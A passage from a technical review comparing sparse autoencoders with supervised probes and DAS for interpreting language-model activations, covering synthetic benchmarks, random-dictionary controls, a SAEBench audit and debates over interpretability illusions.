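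Sam Marks, a co-author of *The Geometry of Truth*, made this point in a discussion of the results, arguing that even if an SAE broke activations down perfectly, probes on a few latents might not generalise much better than ordinary probes. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers that depend on few concepts are more robust, which is not specifically a claim about SAEs. Neel Nanda, a co-author of both the DeepMind and the 113-dataset studies, replied that he would have accepted slightly lower scores. The size of the gap suggested to him that the SAE had not found the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't one of the model's concepts or because the SAE was poor. The result was one of several that led the DeepMind team to give SAE research lower priority.

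Marks thinks a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the latents to choose which ones a probe may use. The pruning experiment on "living room" and two other tasks was close to this, with o1 choosing the latents instead of a person, and its gains were small. But it covered only three tasks, and the latent for laboratory equipment shows that the results depend heavily on good descriptions.

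The linear probe's near-perfect score may not carry over to other kinds of shift either. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that linear probes and SAEs both fail when familiar concepts appear in new combinations. For detecting harmful intent, though, a probe that takes almost no compute to train generalized to jailbreaks absent from its training data, and the SAE probes did worse even with a dictionary fine-tuned for the task.

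## Tests with known answers, random controls and repeated runs

When an SAE does badly on a concept in a real model, its dictionary may be poor, or the model may have no feature that matches the concept. Nobody has a list of a real model's features, so researchers can't directly check which explanation is right. Artificial activations avoid this problem because the researcher chooses the features.

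### Activations built from known features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who built *SynthSAEBench*, start with 16,384 random directions in a space of 768 dimensions and adjust them slightly to reduce their overlap. Each direction still has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour. They estimate that a billion features would overlap about as much in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. Each activation is a sum

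h = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + c₁₆₃₈₄d₁₆₃₈₄ + b

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i, cᵢ is its strength and b is a constant. Most of the strengths are zero, and about 34 features are active at once.

The pattern of active features imitates some properties of language. A few features are very common and most are rare, as with words. Some tend to occur together. Two-thirds of the features are arranged in trees. A feature in a tree can be active only if its parent is, and only one child of the same parent can be active at a time, much as "dog" implies "animal" and excludes "bird".

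The SAEs in the benchmark have 4,096 latents and train on 200 million activations. Each latent serves as a detector for the feature whose direction it matches best, and any nonzero value counts as a detection. The best design, the Matryoshka SAE, trains each nested portion of its dictionary to reconstruct the activation by itself. Its F1 peaked at about 0.88, against 0.974 for logistic regression. Letting more latents be active at once produced more true positives but also more false positives, and no setting closed the gap.

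The scoring is not quite even. Each probe had a threshold tuned on labelled data, while the latents' threshold was fixed at zero. But the SAE's average covers only the features that its latents match best, so a common feature with no latent does not lower its score. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, gave SAEs on the same data more help by training probes on the 16 best latents for each feature. For single features within the dictionary's capacity, nearly every SAE exceeded 99% accuracy. But half of his test examples were positive, which hides false alarms. If a feature is active in 1% of activations, a detector that is right on 99% of positives and 99% of negatives has a precision of 50%.

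The gap shows that SAEs can lose to supervised methods even when every concept is a feature with its own direction. It doesn't show how much of the gap on a real model has the same cause. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they had to guess the number of features, their overlap and their hierarchy, and that real activations may have properties nobody has thought to include.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's main evidence that their results carry over to real models is that the same SAE designs behave similarly there. Matryoshka SAEs detect concepts well and reconstruct poorly in both settings. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time to explain whatever the earlier ones left over, do the opposite. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, the Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed the activations better but matched the true features worse.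 Low reconstruction error is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the right features.

One remaining possible excuse for the SAEs is that a dictionary of 4,096 latents cannot hold 16,384 features, so training encourages blending them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this mismatch because they expect real models to have more features than any SAE has latents.

### Dictionaries of the right size

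In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random features, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, so a mismatch in either number could not explain a poor result.

When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about two-thirds of the variance. BatchTopK, which limits the total number of active latents across a batch of activations instead of the number for each activation, had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8 for only 3 of the 3,200 features. The TopK result shows that the other three designs failed even though the data contained enough information to find the features.

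The researchers then let the features' frequencies range from about 6% to three in a million. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other designs 7% to 9%, with explained variance around 0.71. These percentages sound worse than they are, because the SAEs recovered mostly the commonest features. The frequencies cover 4.3 powers of ten evenly on a logarithmic scale, so the commonest fraction q of features accounts for roughly

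1 − 10^(−4.3q)

of all feature activity. That is 50% for q = 0.07, 59% for q = 0.09 and 99% for q = 0.43. An SAE that misses nine-tenths of the features may still have found most of what is active in a typical activation. This is little comfort to someone who wants to use SAEs for discovery, since the common features are probably the ones people would think of anyway.

The test was also harsh, because random directions this crowded have a cosine similarity of about 0.36 with their nearest neighbour, more than twice the figure in *SynthSAEBench*. The two studies also had conflicting results about which designs work. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on *SynthSAEBench*, TopK matched the true directions best and Matryoshka worst. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test plain TopK, but they found Matryoshka better than BatchTopK and JumpReLU. The studies used different training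 settings and measures of similarity, and it is unclear which of these differences matters.

### Dictionaries with random parts

Nobody can count the features an SAE recovers from a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues tested how much an SAE's benchmark scores depend on what it has learned. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, along with three restricted versions. In the frozen-decoder version, the decoder directions stay at their random starting values and only the encoder learns. In the frozen-encoder version, the encoder directions stay random while the encoder's thresholds and the decoder learn. In the soft-frozen version, the decoder directions can change, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

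The table gives averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents. The probing columns show accuracy using the best latent or the best five, selected using labels.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
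| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

In single runs with 160 or more active latents, the trained SAE scored 0.72 to 0.74 on RAVEL and the frozen decoder 0.57 to 0.62.

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs, but the table supports a weaker claim. The frozen decoder comes close to the trained SAE on probing and the soft-frozen decoder comes close on RAVEL, but neither comes close on both. The researchers also ran significance tests on single-latent probing and RAVEL across two models and three layers, and the trained SAE was reliably better in 41 of 60 comparisons.

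The soft-frozen decoder can also learn more than its name suggests. A unit vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 to a direction perpendicular to that starting point. A random direction in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically has a similarity of about 0.02 to any given feature, so the decoder can move much closer to real features during training. But this doesn't fully explain its score, because raising the limit to 0.95, which leaves a similarity of at most 0.31, lowered the RAVEL score only to 0.681.

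At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and in Llama-3-8B, trained SAEs scored 0.51 to 0.53 on RAVEL and those with frozen decoders scored about 0.49. Leaving the model unchanged scores about 0.5, so none of these SAEs helped much with the edit, and their similar scores are weak evidence that the two kinds are equally good.

At layer 12, the trained SAEs' RAVEL score in *SAEBench* covers about 60% of the gap between doing nothing and the supervised ceiling. The controls, which have frozen decoders, cover between 15% and 32%. A good part of the trained SAEs' success therefore depends on the directions they learned.

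Chanin also randomised both the encoder and the decoder, adjusting only the threshold so that the usual number of latents was active. The RAVEL score then fell from 0.697 to 0.291. It dropped below 0.5 because *SAEBench* leaves out the reconstruction error, so a bad reconstruction destroys the model's information about the city. RAVEL can therefore detect a dictionary that has learned nothing, even if it has trouble detecting one that has learned only half of what it should.

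### Why labels make a random dictionary look good

Probing tests use labels to pick the best of tens of thousands of latents, and some of those will fit the labels by luck. Suppose two classes of text have mean activations ten standard deviations apart, with equal variation in every direction. A latent whose direction has a cosine similarity s to the line between the means classifies texts with accuracy Φ(5s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In 2,304 dimensions, a typical random direction has s ≈ 0.017 and gets 53% right. The best of 73,728 random directions has s ≈ 0.092 and gets 68% right, although the dictionary has learned nothing about the concept. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the numbers will differ, but a latent can still score well by luck.

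A learned mask is even more flexible because it can combine many latents. Directions that are useless individually may add up to roughly the change the test requires.

In Chanin's experiment, probes on five latents scored 0.858 with a trained SAE and 0.744 with the fully random one. Guessing would score about 0.5, so the random SAE achieved

(0.744 − 0.5) / (0.858 − 0.5) ≈ 68%

of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. Shuffling the decoder directions among the latents left the score at 0.857, because probing uses only the encoder. A latent that detects a concept well may therefore have a decoder direction that has nothing to do with it.

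All this makes a high score on such tests weaker evidence that an SAE is good. For example, *AxBench*'s detection scores rose a lot when labels were used to choose the latent, but some of that rise may come from searching a large dictionary. Running the same search on a random dictionary would show how much. The results are more convincing as criticism of SAEs as tools, because the SAEs had the benefit of this search and still lost to DiffMean. But where trained and random dictionaries score almost the same, the test can't distinguish a good dictionary from a bad one, so a low score is weak evidence that the latents are the wrong units.

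### SAEs on untrained models

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the model instead of the SAE. The latents received good interpretability scores although the model had learned nothing.

*SAEBench* reports a similar control on Pythia-1B, a small public language model. It compares SAEs trained on layer 10 of the finished model with SAEs trained on the same layer with its random starting weights. The finished model's SAEs scored only slightly better on interpretability, measured by how well a written description predicts a latent's activity, but much better on probing.

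An untrained transformer still passes along information about the tokens it receives, so a latent can respond to one word and get an accurate description even though the model has computed nothing of interest about that word. A good description therefore shows only that a latent responds to something recognisable in the text, though people often take it to show more.

Supervised methods have the same problem. Probes on the full activations were 94% accurate with the trained model and 84% accurate with the untrained one. Most of what those probes detected was available before the model was trained, so a probe's high accuracy is no better evidence of what the model has learned.

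### An audit of SAEBench

*SAEBench* has eight metrics, and Chanin audited the ones meant to measure an SAE's general quality. These include RAVEL, the interpretability score, and probing on five datasets. A later addition uses the 113 datasets collected by Kantamneni and colleagues. The other two audited metrics test whether setting latents to zero removes one concept without affecting others.

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. It sets the latents most associated with gender to zero and measures how much the classifier's accuracy on unbiased data improves. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses one probe for each class, such as each profession. It sets the latents for one class to zero and checks whether that class's probe loses more accuracy than the others.

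Chanin first ran each test five times on one Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random seed. If the scores have standard deviation s, then two SAEs tested once each must differ by about

2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

before the difference is reliable at the 95% level.

| Test | Mean score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Probing, 113 datasets, five latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
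| Probing, 5 datasets, five latents | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| Interpretability score | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents set to zero | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Probing, 5 datasets, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| TPP, 50 latents set to zero | 0.094 | 0.083 |
| SCR, 500 latents set to zero | 0.351 | 0.086 |

A repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing. To check whether the tests ranked SAEs correctly, Chanin trained 35 of them on the *SynthSAEBench* data, where he could calculate how closely their latents matched the true features. Single-latent probing did fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.70. TPP with 10 latents had a correlation of −0.03. SCR had a correlation of 0.65 with 10 latents but −0.64 with 500, so the larger version tended to give worse SAEs higher scores. Even with 10 latents, SCR ranked a perfect dictionary, made from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Chanin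 could not check RAVEL or the interpretability score this way because they need real text.

For the third check, Chanin tracked the scores of new SAEs on Gemma-2-2B during training. With 500 latents set to zero, SCR and TPP both fell as training went on, as if the SAEs were getting worse. He recommends that researchers stop using these two tests. The tests' flaws do not affect the main case against SAEs, because *MIB*, *AxBench* and the 113-dataset study did not rely on either one.

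### Whether the gaps exceed the noise

On RAVEL, the gap between the supervised ceiling of 0.87 and a typical SAE score of 0.72 is nearly forty times the smallest reliable difference. But that threshold accounts only for the noise from repeating the test on one SAE. Scores for Korznikov's fully trained SAEs had a standard deviation of 0.049 across seeds, which presumably reflects differences between training runs. The gap is about three times that, and several groups have reported scores near 0.72, so it is probably not due to luck. The gap in *SynthSAEBench* is also reliable, because scores hardly varied over five training runs.

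Smaller gaps are less certain. In *AxBench*, the SAE trailed DiffMean by 0.025 when the latent was chosen using labels. Chanin did not audit *AxBench*, and his thresholds for probing range from 0.004 to 0.035, so we can't tell from them whether a gap of that size is reliable. In *MIB*, the mask on latents trailed the mask on neurons by 6.2 points on average, using public SAEs that Google and others had trained once. If retraining shifts *MIB* scores as much as it seems to shift RAVEL scores, the rows that differ by two or three points are weak evidence about which coordinates are better. The 17-point deficit on answer position in Gemma-2 would be hard to attribute to retraining.

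Comparisons between similar SAEs are the least reliable. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design three times each and calculated 34 scores for every run. Only seven separated the variants reliably, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several others, including single-latent probing on five datasets, a different variant scored best with each of the three training seeds. This makes SAEs harder to improve, because researchers may be unable to detect small but real gains.

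### Different runs, different dictionaries

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained the same SAE with different random seeds. According to Chanin, they found that the runs shared only about 30% of their features. Most of the features therefore depend on the seed, which is a problem for the view that they are the model's own units.

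The other 70% are not necessarily spurious. Suppose a model has N equally learnable features and each SAE finds a random L of them. Two SAEs would then share a fraction L/N, so an overlap of 30% would mean that the model has about 3.3 times as many features as the dictionary has latents, and every latent could be genuine. But the synthetic results show that the latents that differ may also be spurious, since three of Korznikov's designs had room for every feature and filled their dictionaries with something else. Comparing repeated runs on synthetic data would help, because one could check whether the latents that differ between runs match true features.

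Instability also affects how well a dictionary steers. Kendiukhov (2026) found this in *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model*, using AION-1, a transformer trained on data from five sky surveys. One of the model's inputs is a map that marks where the survey's software detected an object. Moving the mark by 25 pixels without changing the image cut the model's median estimate of a galaxy's brightness by about three-quarters. Kendiukhov then steered the model to reverse this drop and measured recovery, the share of the lost brightness that steering restored.

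In one experiment, a DiffMean direction recovered 46% and a random vector of the same length recovered 5%. At twice the strength, DiffMean recovered 89% and the random vector 66%, so a high recovery means little unless a random vector recovers much less at the same strength. A separate experiment compared DiffMean with 15 sparse dictionaries that differed in width, sparsity and random seed. Recovery ranged from 26% to 75%, and changing only the seed moved it by up to 18 points. A dictionary's accuracy in reconstructing the activations did not predict how well it steered.

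Thirteen of the 15 dictionaries lost to DiffMean. Kendiukhov points out that the spread between seeds was larger than the gap to the linear baselines, so testing a single dictionary could not have settled the comparison. A researcher who trained only one of the other two might have reported a success for sparse dictionaries. The losses still show a clear tendency, but the task suited DiffMean unusually well. DiffMean's direction was the average difference between activations with the correct map and with the displaced one, and the steering had to reverse exactly that change.

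## Whether a winning score shows that the supervised method found the model's own variable

DAS has the same kind of advantage in *RAVEL* and *MIB* as DiffMean had with the galaxies, because it trains on the same kind of swap that the benchmarks score. Training on swaps suits someone who wants to change what a model says about a city. But Mueller and colleagues also use the score to judge whether a method has located a variable inside the model. A lower score for an SAE shows that it missed a variable DAS found only if the model itself uses the subspace that DAS returns.

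### What held-out entities and prompts rule out

A flexible enough subspace could learn a separate correction for each city in the training data. It would then fail on new cities, which is why Huang and colleagues tested on held-out ones. Testing on new prompt templates exposes a subspace that depends on particular wording. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) found in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that DAS did overfit when its training sentences contained only a few names.

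But a subspace can work for every city and template through a pathway that the model never uses on its own. Held-out examples don't reveal this, because the pathway works on them too. Makelov and colleagues tested DAS on new names, objects, places and templates in their main experiment on GPT-2 small, and it still returned such a direction.

### A direction that works without being used

Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x to its output. It has three hidden neurons,

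h = (x, 0, x) and y = 2h₂ + h₃

The first neuron varies with x but does not affect the output. The second would affect the output strongly, but it is always zero. Only the third both varies with x and affects the output. If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, a successful swap should change the output from 1 to 5.

| What is swapped | Hidden neurons afterward | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
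| First neuron | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second neuron | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third neuron | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last row follows from the DAS formula with a single direction. The source and base activations differ by (4, 0, 4), whose dot product with v is 4/√2, so the swap adds (4/√2)v = (2, 2, 0). The swap lets the first neuron's information about the input affect the output through the second neuron, a connection the network itself never makes. DAS would give v and the third neuron the same perfect score.

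Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, on the sentences about Mary and John. They used DAS to look for the variable recording which of the two names comes first, and ran it in two places at layer 8. One was the MLP, a block that processes each token position separately. Earlier research had found that this MLP contributes little to the task. The other was the residual stream, the running total to which every block adds its output.

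The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name. At 100% the average preference is gone, and above 100% it has reversed.

| What is swapped | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 124% |
| The direction found by DAS | 47% | 141% |
| The same direction, minus the part that later weights ignore | 14% | 128% |

In the MLP, swapping one direction had a sizeable effect even though swapping the whole activation had none. Most of that effect depended on a part of the direction that later layers don't use. The researchers found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices. This is their best evidence that a direction can have an effect without being the model's own variable, because random weights can't contain anything GPT-2 learned about the order of names.

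### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard these directions as facts about how networks represent things. They mainly argue that the test for illusions would also classify the small network's third neuron as one, though everyone agrees that this neuron carries the signal. The output weights are (0, 2, 1), and the part of (0, 0, 1) that lies along them is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Using only that part in the swap gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

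This result depends on whether the remaining vector, which is shorter than one unit, is rescaled. A swap along the line it spans requires scaling it to length one. The output is then 5, so the third neuron passes. Rescaling reduces the discrepancy, although Wu and colleagues state that it would increase it. The supposedly illusory direction also passes, because its remainder lies on the same line. Without rescaling, that direction gives 2.6 and does better than the third neuron. The test therefore can't separate the two directions in this network, which supports the reply's wider point. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial there, since rotating the hidden layer exchanges the two directions' roles. In GPT-2, the comparable rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

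The reply is stronger on the experiments. In the MLP, the DAS direction changed the model's answer only about 4% of the time, compared with 70% to 75% in the residual stream. By the accuracy score that DAS papers normally use, 4% is a failure, so researchers using that score would not have claimed a discovery. Makelov and colleagues instead measured the change in the model's preference between names, arguing that several components often contribute to the same task and that three such effects together would change the answer. Wu and colleagues point out that this measure can mislead, since lowering the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes half the preference without changing any answers.

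They also criticise an experiment in which Makelov and colleagues trained a new direction for each pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. A direction trained on one pair only has to make the model return the source's answer, so its success is weak evidence about how the model stores facts. Proper held-out tests would have revealed this problem.

The two groups agree more than their exchange suggests, since Makelov and colleagues present the residual-stream direction as a success for DAS. It had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the name-copying attention heads are most sensitive, and the heads that earlier research identified as the signal's source wrote to it. They recommend using DAS in the residual stream, where the signal from earlier components can't bypass the edit at the same token position. Huang and colleagues did so in *RAVEL*,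 so the MLP result is only indirect evidence against DAS's scores on that benchmark.

### Spurious features in the residual stream

Using the residual stream only partly removes the problem. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) consider a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". They add a neuron that records the subject's gender and has no outgoing connections. With a map that combines this neuron with the direction for grammatical number, a swap from "man" to "woman" can change the verb from "is" to "are", so it looks as if the model uses gender to choose the verb. Unlike the silent neuron in the earlier example, the number direction is active in normal use.

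An ordinary DAS rotation limits how strongly it can make such a connection. If the source and base activations differ by a vector Δ, the swap can move the activation along any direction perpendicular to Δ by at most

½‖Δ‖

Suppose gender and number are each coded as −1 or +1, and the two subjects differ only in gender. The swap can then move number at most from −1 to 0, halfway to the plural. If the model represents gender more strongly than number, the swap may move number far enough to make it plural. A linear map that can also stretch or skew the space has no such limit. Sutter and colleagues trained linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations and found spurious features of this kind in agreement and in two-digit addition.

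The rule about gender is easy to reject, since the model doesn't follow it on ordinary sentences. Addition is harder, because an account of how the model adds can predict the right sums and still describe the wrong steps. Sutter and colleagues mention that some directions add a constant to a model's arithmetic results. If another direction distinguishes sums that require a carry, a map could connect the two and appear to find a carry variable in a model that adds some other way. DAS's poor results on the carry in *MIB* are reassuring because they show that DAS doesn't find every variable it is used to look for.

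### When the map can bend

DAS assumes that a variable occupies a linear subspace. Some variables may not, so researchers have tried replacing its rotation with a non-linear map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map is unrestricted, the method can match any network to any algorithm for the task that network solves.

In the proof, the map acts as a lookup table. If every input produces a different activation, the map can recover the input from the activation and compute the value of any variable in the proposed algorithm. It stores that value in some coordinates and everything else in others. After a swap, it looks up the answer the algorithm predicts and returns an activation that makes the network give that answer, so the map carries out the algorithm and the network only reads out the result.

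This requires five assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- No two inputs share an activation at any layer.
- At every layer, some activation produces each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable, though they acknowledge that the second and third can fail. Their experiments also included models that don't meet the last one. On the task with Mary and John, non-linear maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on Pythia models with random weights, and also aligned the algorithm with trained models too small to do the task. Linear maps approached perfect accuracy only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and their accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task. However, even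 linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they can also do part of the task's computation themselves.

The theorem does not establish whether a map can be learned from limited data or will work on new inputs. In the main experiments, the training and test sentences differed but could share names. When Sutter and colleagues used entirely separate sets of names for training and testing, the non-linear map failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. It remained perfect on the trained model, where the linear map also did reasonably well. Testing on unseen names therefore distinguished the trained model from the untrained one, at least for this task.

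This supports the main position of defenders of causal abstraction, the theory behind DAS. The theory holds that a network implements an algorithm if interventions on the two have matching effects. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) compare the problem to an old one in philosophy: if any mapping from physical states to computational states is allowed, almost any object can count as running almost any program. They accept that loose rules for mappings would allow too many claims about what a system represents, and argue for studying the question through generalisation and prediction.

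That standard is sensible, but it leaves the choice of map open. Sutter and colleagues say they know of no principled way to trade off a map's complexity against its accuracy. Generalisation to new names also doesn't rule out the kind of direction that Makelov and colleagues found in the MLP, because that direction generalised too.

### Non-linear featurizers at BlackboxNLP 2025

The issue came up in practice when the 2025 BlackboxNLP workshop ran a public competition on *MIB*. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that one team, Hirlimann and colleagues, entered the part on locating variables with two extensions of DAS. One passes the features through a small neural network during training. The other, simpler one, called orthogonal, applies only a squashing function (tanh). The table gives accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over layers,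 with the best layer in brackets.

| Variable | DAS | Orthogonal | Non-linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| City's continent | 75 (83) | 84 (89) | 83 (89) |
| City's country | 58 (64) | 70 (79) | 70 (78) |
| City's language | 63 (70) | 72 (79) | 72 (79) |
| Answer position | 77 (91) | – | 81 (94) |
| Carry in addition | 54 (65) | 53 (65) | – |

On country, the new methods increased the best supervised method's lead over the mask on SAE latents from 8 points to 20. If the higher scores reflect better localisation, DAS's score understated how well the variable can be localised, and the SAE is further from the model's variables than it seemed. If they reflect more fitting, some of DAS's original lead may also come from fitting.

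Arad and colleagues warn that a featurizer may learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model, and ask for more controls. Two results are evidence against pure fitting. The simpler method did as well as the more flexible one on all three city variables, whereas a lookup table should benefit from extra capacity. The score for the carry variable also didn't improve, despite 34,400 training examples. Since the small neural network operates only during training, the map that *MIB* scored may be close to an ordinary rotation. In that case, the team found a better way to train DAS, and the theorem about unlimited maps has little bearing on the result.

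We can't tell from the competition whether the supervised method found the model's own variable, because nobody reported running the new methods on an untrained Llama. The organisers also prepared a private test set with new names for the sentences about Mary and John, but the team didn't enter that task. Running both methods on an untrained model, with separate cities for training and testing, would show how much of the 12-point gain on country comes from the model.

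### What a probe's accuracy shows

Researchers had the same argument about probes several years earlier. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training each probe a second time on labels that have no meaning. For a probe that identifies parts of speech, every distinct word gets a random tag that it keeps throughout. The probe can learn these tags only by memorising words. Its selectivity is

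accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Linear probes predicted parts of speech about as accurately as small neural networks but were more selective, so more of their accuracy came from what the model represents.

A control task is informative only if the same items appear in training and testing. If each text in the 113-dataset study received its own random label, no probe could do better than chance on new texts. The study's good held-out scores already show that the activations contain information related to the labels, but that information may be about punctuation or length rather than the concept.

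A control has to match the shortcut researchers are worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would produce the right answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The paper's control shuffled the labels among activations at the same position, which left position as the only useful clue. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.28 AUROC in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.26 in Qwen-2.5-7B.

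Selectivity can also underrate a probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probing method that scored 94% on parts of speech and 74% on the random tags. Those scores would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but other tests indicated the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that accuracy on random tags depends only on the probe's own ability to learn. Activations usually encode which word the model is processing, so they also help the probe predict the random tags.

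Even a perfectly selective probe may detect something that the model doesn't use. In the small copying network, a probe on the first neuron would recover x exactly, but changing that neuron would have no effect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, takes high selectivity as a sign that the activations genuinely encode a property, which doesn't establish that the model uses it. Wu and colleagues cite neurons in GPT-2 XL that correlated strongly with a concept but had little or no effect on the model's predictions when the concept mattered. The linear probe in *AxBench*, which detected concepts well but steered poorly, fits the same pattern.

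### What a fair contest would hold constant

Each method should receive the same labels, but this does not equalise how much it can do with them. A DAS subspace with k dimensions in a space of d has

k(d − k)

free parameters. In Gemma-2-2B, where d is 2,304, that is 2,303 for one dimension and 220,400 for a hundred. A mask makes one choice per coordinate, or 16,384 choices for the smallest SAE. The kind of flexibility also matters. A latent's encoder and decoder directions can differ, so a mask on latents can connect unrelated properties too, and the limit on rotations does not apply to it.

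Counting parameters is therefore a poor substitute for a control. A better approach is to run every method on the same network with random weights and report

accuracy on the trained network − accuracy on the random network

Sutter and colleagues note that Arora and colleagues had already adapted Hewitt and Liang's control tasks to causal interventions in 2024. The random dictionaries discussed earlier serve a similar purpose for SAEs.

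Researchers should also control the number of candidates, because reporting the best of many layers makes lucky matches more likely, just as searching a large dictionary does. They should choose the latent, the layer and the number of dimensions on validation data, and give each method a similar number of attempts. The test data should combine new entities with new templates, since a method may pass when only one of them is new but fail when both are.

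Linear DAS withstands these objections best when it uses few dimensions, works in the residual stream and succeeds on new entities in a trained network but not in a random one. The direction for name order in GPT-2 small has the strongest support, because Makelov and colleagues also traced which heads write to it and which read from it. *MIB*'s answer-position result is also encouraging, because DAS averaged 77% accuracy in Gemma-2 with only 110 training questions, far fewer than the parameters of even a single direction. The activations must therefore contain a regular pattern, but finding out whether Gemma uses it to choose its answer would require the same tracing of heads.

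## Experiments and audits in which the concept is not known in advance

Every comparison so far began with a concept or variable that somebody had already named. DiffMean and DAS both require one, so a researcher can't use them to find out which concepts matter in the first place. On this view, SAEs were built for that kind of discovery, and the supervised methods beat them at a different task.

### The argument from discovery

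Peng and colleagues point out that SAEs had lost on tasks that start with a known concept, including making a model unlearn one, but had done well at discovering unknown concepts, such as what makes people click on a headline. "Unknown" here means only that the researcher doesn't know the concept is relevant. For example, a researcher may know what surprise is but not that it predicts clicks.

Their explanation is that there are far too many possible concepts to test each one. A dictionary reduces them to a list short enough to search but precise enough to be useful. One of their examples is a couplet that Anthropic's researchers studied using a close relative of the SAE. The first line ends in "grab it" and the model's second line ends in "rabbit". A latent for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which suggested that the model plans its rhymes. Interventions confirmed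 this. A latent for animals in general would not have shown whether the model had planned the rhyme.

They also argue that errors do less damage in discovery. Suppose a latent leads a researcher to suspect that headlines about protests get more clicks. A person or a language model can then label the headlines for protest, and the researcher can compare those labels with the clicks without using the latent again. This comparison would still work if the latent had missed half of the protest headlines, but a detector built on the latent would keep missing half of them.

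This check catches false discoveries but not missed ones. If the dictionary has no latent for the concept that matters most, checking the other latents won't reveal it. In Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic experiments, most SAEs recovered little beyond the most common features, which suggests that such gaps occur often.

The comparison with supervised methods also leaves out the most relevant alternatives to SAEs for finding unknown concepts. A language model can read the texts and list concepts, and a person can look for concepts in clusters of similar texts, principal components or neurons. A supervised probe can also help if it predicts the outcome instead of a concept. For example, a researcher could train a probe to predict clicks and then read the headlines it scores highest. An ordinary classifier revealed the punctuation shortcut in the ChatGPT dataset in much the same way. Only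 experiments can show whether SAEs are better at discovery than these alternatives.

### Finding what predicts an outcome

Peng and colleagues' main evidence is HypotheSAEs, a method by Movva and colleagues (2025). Movva is also a co-author of the position paper. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes its three steps:

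1. An SAE converts the embedding of each document, a vector that represents the whole text, into a set of latents.
2. A statistical model picks the latents that best predict an outcome, such as clicks. One option is LASSO, a regression that sets most coefficients to zero.
3. A language model compares texts that strongly activate a latent with texts that don't activate it, and describes the difference. The description becomes the hypothesis.

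HypotheSAEs uses labels, but they record the outcome, not the concept. Rival methods can use the same labels. Movva and colleagues compared HypotheSAEs with prompting a language model, topic models, short word sequences, and picking embedding coordinates without an SAE. Peng and colleagues report that HypotheSAEs produced more statistically significant hypotheses than these baselines and that raters found them more helpful.

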